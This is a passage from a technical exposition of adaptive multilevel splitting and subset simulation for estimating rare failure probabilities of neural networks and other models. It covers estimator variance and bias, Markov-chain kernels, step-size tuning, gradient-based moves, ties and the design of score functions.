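The engineers' limit-state function falls as the structure gets closer to failure, whereas a score rises. Failure occurs when the function reaches zero or below, so Kanjilal and Bect write the levels as a falling sequence that ends at zero. For the digit network, the limit-state function would be the 7's number minus the highest number of any wrong digit, which is the margin with its sign reversed. Engineers call the relative error the coefficient of variation.

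## How accurate is a splitting estimate in theory?

The accuracy of a splitting estimate is easiest to work out in an ideal case, where the algorithm replaces each discarded particle with an independent draw from the exact distribution above the current level. A run on a neural network can only approximate these draws with a Markov kernel. Guyader and colleagues treat the ideal case as a guide to the best performance the real algorithm could reach.

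### Fixed levels

Suppose that the tester fixes K levels in advance, with level probabilities p₁ to p_K. Each level gets N independent draws, so by the Monte Carlo formula the squared relative error of its measured share is (1 − pₖ)/(pₖN). The shares are independent of each other, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, and the estimate is correct on average. Its relative variance, which is the square of the relative error, is

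(1 + (1 − p₁)/(p₁N)) × … × (1 + (1 − p_K)/(p_KN)) − 1

*Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) derives this kind of product one level at a time. When N is large, the exact formula is close to the sum of the terms (1 − pₖ)/(pₖN). For six levels with pₖ = 0.1 and N = 1,000 particles, the sum is 0.0540 and the exact value is 0.0552.

With equal level probabilities, the sum falls as the number of levels grows. At p = 10⁻⁶, it is 54/N with six levels and 19.9/N with twenty. The limit is ln(1/p)/N, which is 13.8/N here, and the last-particle algorithm essentially reaches it.

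### Why the number of replacements is a Poisson variable

The last-particle estimate, (1 − 1/N)^J, depends only on J, the number of replacements. To find the distribution of J, we assign each particle a depth, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a random input scores higher. If one input in ten scores higher than a particle, the particle's depth is 2.3. Failure begins at depth ln(1/p), which is 13.8 for p = 10⁻⁶. The tester can't compute depths but doesn't need them, because sorting particles by score gives the same order.

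A random input lies deeper than d with probability e⁻ᵈ, so its depth is an exponential variable with mean 1. This holds for any network and input distribution, as long as the score has a continuous distribution. The smallest of N independent depths is also exponential, with mean 1/N, so the first level lies at a depth of about 1/N. Exponential variables are memoryless, so if a particle lies deeper than the first level, its distance beyond that level is again exponential with mean 1. The same is true of the new particle that replaces the shallowest one, so the population's depths beyond the first level have the same distribution as the original population's depths beyond zero.

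The level therefore descends in independent steps with mean 1/N until it passes ln(1/p). Events separated by such steps form a Poisson process, so the number within a distance of ln(1/p) is Poisson with mean N ln(1/p). The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the 13,800 replacements in the normal example have a standard deviation of 117.

Write μ for the mean N ln(1/p). The average of the estimate is the sum over all j of the Poisson probability e^(−μ) μʲ/j! times (1 − 1/N)ʲ. This sum equals e^(−μ/N), which is p, so the estimate is unbiased (correct on average) for any number of particles. Repeating the calculation with the square of the estimate gives

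relative variance = p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ ln(1/p)/N

### What a 10% error costs

A relative error of 10%, or a relative variance of 0.01, requires about 1,400 particles and 19,000 replacements at p = 10⁻⁶. If each replacement takes 20 moves and each move takes one run of the network, the total is about 380,000 runs, compared with 10⁸ for plain Monte Carlo.

For a fixed relative error, the number of particles and the number of replacements per particle both grow in proportion to ln(1/p), so the number of network runs grows with the square of ln(1/p). Splitting therefore needs four times as many runs at p = 10⁻¹² as at 10⁻⁶. Plain Monte Carlo needs fewer runs when failures are common. With 20 moves per replacement, the two methods need the same number of runs at a failure probability of about 10⁻³. With the 1,000 moves that Webb and colleagues used on digits, that point would be about 7 × 10⁻⁶.

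The replacements don't have to happen one at a time. When a run replaces the k lowest particles in each round, the results of Bréhier and colleagues imply that the variance rises only by a fraction of about (k − 1)/(2N). Replacing 100 of 1,000 particles at once therefore adds about 5%. The table gives the ideal cost at p = 10⁻⁶ when the run leaves the survivors where they are and redraws only the rest:

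| Share kept in each round | Relative variance | Particles for a 10% error | Rounds | Draws in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but one particle | 13.8/N | 1,400 | 19,000 | 21,000 |
| 0.9 | 14.6/N | 1,500 | 131 | 21,000 |
| 0.75 | 16.0/N | 1,600 | 48 | 21,000 |
| 0.5 | 19.9/N | 2,000 | 19 | 21,000 |
| 0.1 | 54/N | 5,400 | 5 | 30,000 |

Keeping half the particles requires no more draws than the last-particle algorithm and takes 19 rounds instead of 19,000. Keeping a tenth requires about 45% more draws but takes only five rounds.

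The ranking changes if the algorithm also moves the survivors, as Webb and colleagues' version does. Every round then takes N draws, and keeping a fraction p₀ = 0.75 of the samples takes about 78,000 draws, compared with about 32,000 for p₀ = 0.1. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) compares values of p₀ for a fixed total number of samples and finds those between 0.1 and 0.3 about equally efficient. The ideal formula gives the same result when every round uses N samples.

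### Most estimates fall below the truth

The logarithm of the last-particle estimate is J times a constant, and J is close to normal when it is large. The estimate is therefore roughly log-normal, with a long tail of high values. Its average equals p, but a few very high estimates raise that average, so most estimates are below p.

In an extreme case with 10 particles and a true failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the median estimate is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, about a third of the true value, and 77% of runs come out too low. About one run in a hundred gives an estimate more than ten times the true value. With 100 particles, the median is 10% below the true value and 59% of runs are too low. The skew disappears as the number of particles grows. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) proves that the error becomes normally distributed in this limit,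 for any fixed number of particles replaced at a time.

A confidence interval should take the skew into account. Guyader and colleagues give an approximate 95% interval, which runs from the estimate divided by a factor to the estimate multiplied by it:

factor = exp(1.96 × √(ln(1/p̂)/N))

For an estimate of 10⁻⁹ from 100 particles, the 95% interval runs from 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, a factor of 2.4 on either side of the estimate. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations instead would give 6 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, which is too low at both ends, especially the lower one. Narrowing the factor to 1.2 takes about 2,400 particles.

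Several small runs can replace a large one. The sum of independent Poisson variables is also Poisson, so a tester can run 14 populations of 100 particles on separate machines, add up their replacements and treat the total as the J of one run with 1,400 particles. The median of the 14 estimates would be too low. The Poisson law also supports a statistical test of whether p is below a chosen limit, which researchers have since used on image classifiers.

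### Is the estimate biased?

Several papers report a bias of order 1/N, while others prove that there is none. They are describing different estimators.

Bréhier and colleagues prove that the ideal estimate is unbiased for any k, not just k = 1, when each level is the score of the highest discarded particle. If the level is instead the score of the lowest survivor, the estimate is too high on average, even with perfect draws. Suppose m of the N particles survive, and let U be the true chance that a random input reaches the level. The estimate for this step is m/N, and the remaining steps estimate p/U on average, so the expected estimate is p × (m/N) × the average of 1/U. That average is N/(m − 1) when the level is the lowest survivor's score, so each level inflates the estimate by a factor of m/(m − 1). When the level is the highest discarded particle's score, the average is N/m and the estimate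 is unbiased.

With ten particles and two survivors, the estimate is biased by a factor of 2 at every level. Webb and colleagues also place each level at the lowest survivor, but they use 10,000 particles with p₀ = 0.1. This leaves 1,000 survivors, so the bias is 0.1% per level. For their largest network, they use 300 particles with 30 survivors, and the bias is 3.4% per level, or about 18% over the five adaptive levels needed at p = 10⁻⁶. Even then, the ideal relative error is 42%, so random error is larger than the bias. Subset simulation places the level halfway between the lowest survivor and the highest discarded particle, which should roughly halve the bias.

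The engineering papers give a similar account in less detail. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) reports that adaptive levels cause a bias even with independent samples but calls it negligible next to the relative error. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017) states that the bias is of order 1/N and attributes it to both adaptive levels and correlation between samples. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) calls the usual argument for ignoring the bias "slightly cavalier" and warns that the bias could build up from level to level. In the ideal case it does, but slowly, with five levels having about five times the bias of one. This may not hold for real Markov chains, where the errors also depend on how well the particles move.

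### What survives imperfect moves

With fixed levels, the estimate is unbiased even if the kernel mixes poorly, provided that the kernel leaves the conditional distribution unchanged and the algorithm restores the population by copying survivors at random. The first samples come exactly from the input distribution. Neither random copying nor moves by such a kernel change the expected average of any quantity over the population, so each later step is also correct on average.

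An unbiased splitting estimate can still be far from p in every run. Suppose the kernel never moves a particle. At p = 10⁻⁶ with 1,000 particles, 999 runs in 1,000 have no failure among their first draws and return zero. The remaining run returns about 10⁻³ on average, a thousand times too high. The average over all runs is still 10⁻⁶, but the estimate is no more accurate than plain Monte Carlo with 1,000 samples.

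For adaptive levels with real kernels, the guarantees are for large populations. Cérou and Guyader prove that as N grows, the estimate converges to p, even with a fixed number of moves per particle, and its error approaches a normal distribution. Their theorem assumes a score with a continuous, positive density at each level and some smoothness in the kernel and score, which they show to hold in typical cases. The theorem doesn't give the N at which a particular network's error becomes close to normal.

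They also split the variance into two parts. One is the ideal variance, which no kernel can reduce. The other measures how well a particle's starting point still predicts, after the particle has moved, whether its descendants will fail. This part is zero if the particle's new position is independent of its starting point.

An example with 1,000 particles and p₀ = 0.1 shows how large the second part can be. Suppose that at one level a tenth of the surviving images lie in a pocket that leads to failure, the rest do not lead to failure, and the moves never cross between the two groups. Of the 100 survivors, about ten are in the pocket, with a standard deviation of about three. This adds 0.09 to the ideal relative variance of 0.054, which raises the relative error from 23% to 38%. If the pocket held only one image in 10,000, most runs would miss it, which is a worse problem than extra variance.

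### The correlation factor

Engineers usually measure the damage from imperfect moves with a correlation factor γ, which goes back to Au and Beck's analysis. It multiplies the relative variance of a level:

relative variance of level k = (1 − pₖ)/(pₖN) × (1 + γₖ)

According to *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022), N correlated samples give as accurate an estimate as N/(1 + γ) independent ones. At the first level, γ = 0 because the samples are independent.

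The tester computes γ from the chains themselves. Let ρ(j) be the correlation between whether a chain is past the next level now and whether it is past it j steps later. For chains of n states,

γ = 2 × the sum over j from 1 to n − 1 of (1 − j/n) × ρ(j)

At p₀ = 0.1, each survivor grows a chain of ten states. If the correlation halves with every step, γ is 1.6. If it falls by only a fifth per step, γ is 4.4, and 1,000 samples are equivalent to 184 independent ones. If the chains never change state, γ reaches 9, and the 1,000 samples give no more information than the 100 survivors that started the chains. With 5,400 particles and six levels, the error rises from 10% in the ideal case to 15%, 22% and 29% in these three cases. The next section covers how much a better kernel can reduce γ.

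These figures are still optimistic because they treat the levels as independent. A population with too many particles in a promising region at one level tends to have too many at the next, so the errors can push the estimate in the same direction. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the relative errors add instead of their squares, and the total error for six equal levels is √6, or about 2.4, times larger than if the levels were independent. *Rare Event Simulation* gives a formula for the relative variance at a given total number of samples in which the exponent on ln(1/p) ranges from 2 for independent levels to 3 for perfectly correlated errors.

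The ideal theory can be accurate even with real moves. Guyader and colleagues tested it on a detector for hidden watermarks in digital files. Their score was the absolute cosine of the angle between a random vector with 20 coordinates and a secret direction, and a false alarm meant a score above 0.95. The exact probability of a false alarm is 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. They ran the last-particle algorithm 100 times at each population size, with 20 moves per replacement, and the spread of the estimates matched the formula even with ten particles. A version that kept three quarters of the particles matched its own formula only with about 500 particles or more. Guyader and colleagues warn that this problem is extremely regular and that results will surely be worse on others.

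Splitting estimates can be biased for neural networks. Webb and colleagues compared their estimates with 10¹⁰ plain Monte Carlo draws and found that large values of p₀ caused bias, even though the spread over 30 runs was so small that the error bars were barely visible. Close agreement between repeated runs therefore shows that the variance is small, but not that the estimate is right.

### Runs that restart a process

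The restart version of splitting has stronger guarantees because each continuation is an ordinary simulation, so it follows the correct distribution exactly. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) prove in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that its adaptive estimate is unbiased for any score and any number of particles, provided the program handles ties correctly.

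The score still affects the variance. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Delyon and colleagues, 2018) proves a central limit theorem for the last-particle algorithm on diffusions, which are processes that move continuously under random noise. The relative variance is again ln(1/p)/N plus an extra term, which is zero only when all states at the same level have the same chance of failing.

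They also show that the mean squared error is at most 6/N for any number of particles N when the target is the failure probability itself. This bound is useless for rare events, because with 1,000 particles it allows a root-mean-square error of about 0.08, while the failure probability may be 10⁻⁶.

A badly chosen score can make an unbiased estimate look biased. Most of the average then comes from rare runs with very high estimates, and a tester who makes too few runs never sees one. This looks like what happened to Glasserman and colleagues, whose two-queue estimate was forty times too low. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues found that with too few runs, the confidence intervals from two different scores sometimes failed to overlap. Comparing scores is therefore a useful check. All scores lead to the same average, so if two of them give clearly different answers, at least one needs more runs.

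### Ties

The Poisson argument requires a continuous score, so that no two independent inputs have the same score. Copies that fail to move still create ties, but these are harmless in large populations, since Cérou and Guyader show that they don't affect the central limit theorem.

Ties that come from the score itself are more serious. In Zuev's example of twenty coin flips, if the score is the number of heads before the first tail, half of all rounds score zero. A last-particle run deletes the tied particles one at a time, replaces each with a draw that scores at least one, and multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N each time. After N/2 replacements the estimate is about e^(−1/2), or 0.61, when it should be 0.5. Twenty such steps give 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is almost fifty times too high. Adding particles does not remove this error.

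The remedy is to delete all the tied particles together and multiply the estimate by the share that remains. In the coin example, this turns the run into ordinary splitting with fixed levels. The number deleted can vary between rounds, so the estimate has to use the actual number. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues found that such details have a large effect on the restart version, where a process that moves in discrete time steps often produces several paths with the same highest score. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset show that the score needs to be continuous only below the failure threshold, so it can jump at the threshold and give every failure the same value.

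## How are new samples drawn inside a level?

The ideal theory of splitting assumes independent draws, which a real run can't make. A real run copies the surviving samples and moves the copies with a Markov kernel, so its accuracy depends on how quickly the kernel mixes. Mixing is fast if a copy soon becomes nearly independent of the survivor it came from, which is hard to achieve when a network has thousands of inputs.

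### Two tests for every move

In the digit example, let u be the list of 784 pixel noise values, each divided by σ. Under the input distribution, u is standard normal with density φ(u). If P is the probability that the margin is at least L, then the density of u given that the margin is at least L is φ(u)/P where this condition holds and zero elsewhere.

The chain that moved the digit images earlier follows the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which accepts a candidate u′ with probability equal to the density at u′ divided by the density at u, capped at 1. (Lopsided proposals need a correction factor.) P appears in both densities and cancels, so the kernel works without knowing how rare the level is. Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015), in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation*, carry out the rule as two tests:

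1. Keep the candidate with probability min(1, φ(u′)/φ(u)). Otherwise stay at u.
2. Run the network on the candidate. If its margin is below L, stay at u.

The first test takes only arithmetic on the 784 numbers, so a candidate that fails it never costs a network run.

A method from 2011 avoids rejections at the first test by proposing again until a candidate passes. Papaioannou and colleagues found that its estimates were biased, and that the bias grew with more variables and rarer failures. A particle at a very probable point fails the first test most often, because most candidates are less probable than its current point. If it never stays there after a failed test, the run spends too little time at probable points and gives too much weight to improbable ones.

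### Why a plain random walk fails

The simplest proposal adds fresh normal noise w to every coordinate:

u′ = u + h·w

Here h is the step size. The squared length of u is the sum of 784 squared normal numbers, which is nearly always within about 80 of 784. With h = 1, the step adds about another 784, so the candidate's squared length is about 1,568. The density of u is proportional to exp(−|u|²/2), so it is about e³⁹², or 10¹⁷⁰, times lower at a typical candidate than at the current point, and the candidate will practically never pass the first test.

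This happens even though each pixel changes by a reasonable amount, because nearly every random direction in a space of 784 dimensions leads away from the origin. Smaller steps help, and at h = 0.1 about 16% of candidates pass. But with the same step size on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, a candidate would pass less than once in 10⁸⁰ tries.

To keep the pass rate constant, h has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. Papaioannou and colleagues cite the standard result that the random walk is most efficient when about 23% of candidates pass, which corresponds to h = 2.4/√n. Even then, it is only 0.331/n times as efficient as independent sampling. Matching the information in one independent draw takes about 2,400 moves for the digit and about 450,000 for the photograph. Only the quarter or so that pass the first test need a network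 run, but that is still far too many runs.

### Moving one component at a time

Au and Beck's modified sampler applies the first test to each coordinate separately. For each i from 1 to n, it proposes a new value ξ for uᵢ, for instance by adding a random number between −1 and 1. It changes uᵢ to ξ with probability min(1, φ(ξ)/φ(uᵢ)), where φ is now the density of a single normal variable, and otherwise leaves uᵢ alone. After going through all the coordinates, it runs the network once on the resulting point to apply the second test.

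With these steps, each coordinate changes about 80% of the time, so a typical move changes about 630 of the 784 pixels. The chance that no coordinate changes is practically zero, and it shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The method is valid because the coordinates are independent, so φ(u) is a product of one-dimensional densities.

Non-normal input distributions can usually be rewritten in terms of normal variables. If the noise on each pixel is uniform between −ε and ε, the tester can keep a standard normal uᵢ for each pixel and set the noise to ε(2Φ(uᵢ) − 1), where Φ(uᵢ) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below uᵢ. The kernel moves u, and the network receives only the transformed image.

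### The conditional sampler

For normal inputs, a small change to the random walk removes the first test altogether:

u′ = √(1 − h²)·u + h·w, with h between 0 and 1

The random walk fails because it makes u longer. Here, the first term shrinks u to offset the added noise. If each coordinate of u has variance 1, the first term has variance 1 − h² and the second has variance h², so each coordinate of u′ also has variance 1. The pair (u, u′) has the same joint distribution as (u′, u), so a move from one point to the other is as common as the reverse, and every candidate passes the first test regardless of the number of inputs. Papaioannou and colleagues introduced this rule to subset simulation and note that statisticians had already used it for other models.

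Patelli and Au (2015), in *Efficient Monte Carlo algorithm for rare failure event simulation*, also removed the first test by representing each random variable with an arbitrary number of hidden ones. If a normal variable is the scaled sum of very many hidden normal variables, and each hidden variable makes its own small Metropolis move, the sum moves by the conditional sampler's rule.

The second test remains, and its pass rate depends on h. Take a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs, scaled so that it is itself standard normal. The score then moves by the same one-dimensional rule as every input, so the number of inputs makes no difference, and the levels are those of the normal example with failure above 4.75. The table gives the chance that a candidate stays above the level, starting from the average position of the particles there (1.75 at the first level, 4.48 at the fifth):

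| h | Correlation between u and u′ | Passes at level 1 (1.28) | Passes at level 5 (4.26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | almost 100% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 90% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 58% | 13% |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.001% |

At h = 1 the candidate is a fresh random input, so the second test becomes plain Monte Carlo. At h = 0.1 nearly every candidate passes but hardly differs from the current point.

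Papaioannou and colleagues compared the kernels in subset simulation with 1,000 samples per level, repeating each experiment 500 times. With more than about five variables, the conditional sampler was no more accurate than Au and Beck's component-wise method. This makes sense because the two methods make nearly the same move in high dimensions. The component-wise method used normal steps with standard deviation 1, which gives a correlation of about 0.78 between a coordinate's old and new values, and the conditional sampler used a correlation of 0.8. The conditional sampler is simpler, though, with only h to tune.

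### Tuning the step size

No single h suits every level. At h = 0.6, the pass rate in the table falls from 58% at the first level to 13% at the fifth, and it would keep falling as failures became rarer. Papaioannou and colleagues therefore adjust h during the run to keep the pass rate near 44%. The 44% figure comes from the theory of random walks in one dimension, and they argue that it carries over because the only remaining test depends on a single number, the score. Their experiments with 100 variables supported this. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* found that efficiency was almost flat for pass rates between 30% and 50%, so the exact target matters little.

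The adjustment works on batches of chains, each batch being 10% to 20% of the survivors. After batch number t with pass rate a, the algorithm updates

ln h ← ln h + (a − 0.44)/√t

If the first batch at h = 0.6 has a pass rate of 13%, h falls to 0.44. If the second then has a pass rate of 29%, h falls to 0.40. The corrections shrink as t grows, so h settles. The algorithm shuffles the survivors before dividing them into batches. If they were still sorted by score, for example, the step size could depend on where a chain started, which could bias the estimate.

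The tuned sampler had a smaller relative error than both untuned methods at every failure probability tested, and the gains were largest for the rarest failures. It needed no extra runs of the model. In a test on a physical model with 200 random variables, the component-wise method with its fixed step did poorly at small probabilities.

A further refinement gives each input its own step size, proportional to how much that input varies among the survivors. If all the survivors have similar noise on a pixel in the crossbar of the 7, that pixel probably matters for reaching the level, so it should move in small steps. A corner pixel whose noise varies freely among the survivors can take a fresh value each time. Separate step sizes helped when two variables out of 100 dominated the score. They can do harm when all inputs matter about equally, because with 100 survivors each estimated spread is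 off by about 7% by chance.

All this tuning uses a pass rate as a proxy for the real aim of low correlation between successive samples. *Optimality conditions for MCMC in rare event risk analysis* instead uses the gradient of the response to derive how that correlation changes with the step size.

### Using the network's gradients

The conditional sampler does not make the second test easier to pass. Suppose that staying above a level requires ten separate features of the noise to stay strong, and a move at h = 0.3 preserves each of them half the time. Then only about one candidate in a thousand passes. The usual fix is a smaller h, but then the chain moves slowly again, as in the random walk. *Efficient Subset Simulation using Hamiltonian Neural Network enhanced Markov Chain Monte Carlo* describes the same problem with random-walk moves, which work poorly in low-probability regions, especially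 narrow ones.

A neural network offers more information than its score. Back-propagation, the procedure that training uses, computes the gradient of the margin, which is how much the margin would change with each of the 784 inputs. The Langevin kernel is a standard way to use gradients. For a target density π, it proposes

u′ = u + τ·∇ln π(u) + √(2τ)·w

where τ sets the step size and ∇ln π(u) is the direction in which the target's density rises fastest. A Metropolis–Hastings test then corrects for the finite step. Parulekar and Liu apply this kernel to a language model's internal activations.

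With a standard normal target, ∇ln π(u) is −u, and the proposal becomes (1 − τ)·u + √(2τ)·w. This is close to the conditional sampler, except that each coordinate has variance 1 + τ² instead of 1, which the first test has to correct. The network's gradient does not appear in the proposal. The density drops abruptly to zero at the edge of the level, so the proposal has no term that reflects how close a particle is to that edge.

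Soft levels replace the hard cutoff at each level with a gradual one. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, describe a sequence of distributions in which the density φ(u) is multiplied by Φ(s(u)/c), where s(u) is the score and c is a scale that shrinks towards zero. When c is large, a non-failing input with a score of −2 still has some weight. As c approaches zero, so does the weight of every non-failing input. The gradient of the log density contains the gradient of the score, so Langevin moves drift towards failure.

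A run with soft levels weights its particles instead of discarding those with the lowest margins. When c drops from 1 to 0.5, a particle with a margin of −0.5 gets a weight of 0.51, and one with a margin of −2 gets 0.0014. The average weight replaces the share of particles that pass a level, and the running estimate is the product of these averages.

Hamiltonian moves give each particle a random velocity w and let it travel from its position u for a time t as if under a force. For a standard normal target, the path is u·cos t + w·sin t, and stopping when sin t = h gives exactly the conditional sampler. Under a soft level, the gradient of the margin bends the path towards higher margins, so the particle can travel a long way without dropping back. The computer follows this path in short steps, and each step needs a new gradient. *Efficient Subset Simulation using Hamiltonian Neural Network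 enhanced Markov Chain Monte Carlo* calls these gradient computations the method's drawback, particularly for long paths and many inputs, and uses a specially trained neural network to reduce them.

*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) presents an estimator built around these gradients and designed specifically for neural networks. Earlier rare-event methods for classifiers, including the splitting test in the same researchers' *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, treated the network as a black box. With a black-box kernel, trial and error is the only way to find which changes keep the margin high. The 2023 estimator replaces much of that trial and error with back-propagation, and Tit, Furon and Rousset describe it as highly efficient.

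Backward passes reduce the savings from gradient-based moves. Computing a gradient typically takes one or two times as much computation as a forward pass, so a Langevin move takes as much as two or three ordinary moves, and a ten-step Hamiltonian path takes as much as twenty or thirty. This extra computation isn't worthwhile when the score is close to a weighted sum of the inputs, because the conditional sampler already handles any number of inputs. Gradients help more when the region above a level is narrow or curved. They also require access to the network's weights, which an outside tester often lacks.

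### Stuck particles

The clearest sign of poor mixing is particles that never move. If each move has a 0.1% chance of passing both tests, then after 100 moves about 90% of the particles are still where they started, and a population of 1,000 copied from 100 survivors has only about 200 distinct members. Counting the distinct particles at each level takes almost no compute and is more informative than the average pass rate, because particles that move freely in a roomy part of the region can raise the average while others are stuck in a narrow corner.

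A particle can also move at almost every step without getting far from where it started. At h = 0.1, nearly every candidate passes at the fifth level of the normal example, yet after 100 moves a pixel's noise still has a correlation of 0.6 with its starting value.

The tester can measure this by saving each copy's position before the moves and comparing it with the position afterwards. Comparing only the scores is not enough, because particles above the fifth level differ in score by only about 0.2. One or two successful moves can cover that range, so a particle's score quickly loses its correlation with its starting value. With h tuned to a pass rate of 44%, the noise on a typical pixel takes about 90 moves before its correlation with its starting value falls to 0.1. If the next level depends on a pattern in those pixels, the run needs the 90 moves even though the scores look well mixed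 sooner.

A better comparison for images is the cosine of the angle between the noise before and after, which is 1 for a particle that hasn't moved. For two independent noise patterns on 784 pixels, it is typically within about 0.04 of zero. Even unrelated particles have something in common at a deep level, so the right benchmark is the average cosine between particles with different ancestors.

### A population with few ancestors

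Each particle in the first population gets a number from 1 to N, and every copy keeps the number of the particle it came from. The count of distinct numbers at a level is the number of original particles that still have descendants there.

The number of surviving families falls even with perfect moves. With 1,000 particles and p₀ = 0.1, 100 particles survive the first level, and each starts a family of ten copies on average. One copy in ten passes the next level, so each family has one survivor on average, but by chance about 37% of families have none. About 63 families remain after the second level, then 47, 37, 31 and finally 27 at failure. With the 300 particles that Webb and colleagues used for their largest network, the same calculation gives eight families at failure.

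A failing population descended from 27 of the original 1,000 particles is not a sign of trouble, but one descended from only three would be. It would mean that a few families had inherited some advantage that the moves did not erase, so the estimate depended heavily on whether those three particles happened to be in the first draw. This dependence produces the extra variance in Cérou and Guyader's theorem.

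Engineers disagree about whether the chains need a warm-up period, whose states the tester discards. Kinnear and DiazDelaO list this warm-up among the drawbacks of Markov chains. Papaioannou and colleagues say subset simulation doesn't need one, because the survivors already follow the distribution above the level. That is true of any single survivor, at least with fixed levels, but survivors from the same family may be close together, and moving them further apart improves the estimate. Kinnear and DiazDelaO also warn that when the score has several peaks, such methods can be led away from important regions.

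### More particles or more moves?

Suppose a tester can afford a million network runs for moves at p = 10⁻⁶, with p₀ = 0.1 and five rounds of moves. Each round then has 200,000 runs to divide between N particles and M moves per particle:

| Moves M | Particles N | Survivors per level | Relative error with perfect mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 5% |
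| 100 | 2,000 | 200 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 52% |

One move per particle doesn't come close to perfect mixing, so its top result in the last column is misleading. If the particles hardly move, the run can do little more than copy the best of its first 200,000 draws, and there is only an 18% chance that any of those is a failure. With 1,000 moves, the samples may be nearly independent, but 20 survivors are too few for an accurate estimate. The best choice is the smallest M that mixes well enough, with the rest of the budget used for particles.

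To find a large enough number of moves M, a tester can make several low-compute runs at some M, then double M and repeat until the average estimate stops changing and the family counts stop rising. Webb and colleagues made a similar check when they compared 100 and 1,000 moves. If in doubt, it is safer to make too many moves, because too few may bias the estimates without making repeated runs disagree, as happened to Webb and colleagues. Disagreement between repeated runs does reveal too few particles. However, the hardware is better suited to many particles and few moves.

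Standard subset simulation avoids the choice because it keeps every state of its chains. But at p₀ = 0.1 each chain makes nine moves per level, so any line of descent includes at most 45 moves over five rounds. That is plenty for a score that behaves like a weighted sum, but half of the 90 moves that a pixel's noise needed above.

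## What must the score function provide?

A kernel only keeps a particle above the current level. Whether that brings the particle any closer to failure depends on the score. A usable score meets four conditions:

1. The top level coincides with failure, so an input reaches the threshold exactly when it fails.
2. Inputs that do not fail get different scores, so the run can rank them.
3. No large group of inputs shares a single score.
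4. Higher scores lead towards the places where most of the failures lie.

### What breaks without them

If some failing inputs score below the threshold, the estimate omits their probability, however many particles are used. Non-failing inputs that score above the threshold do no harm if the tester checks for them. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues require only that every failure lies above the threshold. Their program then multiplies the estimate by the share of final particles that failed. In one of their runs, all 20 particles passed the threshold but only 6 had failed, so the last factor was 0.3. A score can therefore guide the particles while a separate test determines which inputs count as failures.

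Shared scores are a more serious problem because they can stall the run. Suppose that 95% of the particles share the lowest score. The algorithm of Webb and colleagues sets the next level at the 90th percentile of the scores, which is that same lowest score. Every particle reaches the level, so the algorithm discards none of them and multiplies its estimate by 1. Because the estimate doesn't change, it never falls below the floor P_min, which would end the run. The algorithm therefore repeats the same round until a tenth of the particles happen to be above the lowest score at the same time.

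A better program puts the level just above the plateau, but then it relies on chance to draw inputs above the plateau. Let Δ be the chance that an input on or above the plateau is strictly above it. With N independent draws, the squared relative error of this step is (1 − Δ)/(ΔN). *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) gives an alternative that redraws each particle until it lands above the plateau and counts the attempts. This reduces the squared relative error to about (1 − Δ)/N but takes about N/Δ draws. For Δ = 0.01 and 1,000 particles, the first method has a relative error of 31% with 1,000 draws, and the second has 3% with about 100,000. Plain Monte Carlo would do equally well on this step with the same number of draws.

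Many small plateaus are tolerable. Walter estimated the probability, about 6 × 10⁻²⁰, that a random assignment of 75 true-or-false variables satisfies 325 logical conditions. With the number of conditions met as the score, the redrawing method with 1,000 particles had a relative error of about 18%. A continuous score designed for this problem had a relative error of 33% with a similar number of samples, although the ideal theory predicted 12%. Walter's explanation is that the continuous score can make it harder to sample above a level.

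Walter also shows that adding a random tie-breaker to each score restores the Poisson law of the last-particle algorithm. This corrects the formula but doesn't improve the search, because a random number contains no information about which particle is closer to failure. The program must still count ties properly. When Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues deliberately replaced only one of several tied paths at each step, their average estimate of a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ was 1.4 × 10⁻¹².

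For fixed inputs, the direction of the score would not matter if the draws were perfect, because the ideal relative variance is ln(1/p)/N for any continuous score. In practice, the kernel makes local moves. If the highest-scoring images below the threshold look nothing like the failing ones, the kernel can only approach the failing images in small steps and may never reach them.

### Only the order counts

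Adaptive splitting uses only the ranking of the scores. If we replace the score s with g(s), where g is any strictly increasing function, and apply g to the failure threshold, the particles sort in the same order, the same ones survive, and a candidate passes the new level exactly when it passed the old one. With the same random numbers, both runs return the same estimate, so the margin, its exponential and its cube are interchangeable as scores.

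Rescaling the score still has an effect in some cases. A tester who fixes the levels in advance has to convert them too. Subset simulation usually places a level halfway between two scores, and rescaling shifts that level slightly within the gap. Rescaling does matter for soft levels and the gradient moves that go with them, because they use the size of the score.

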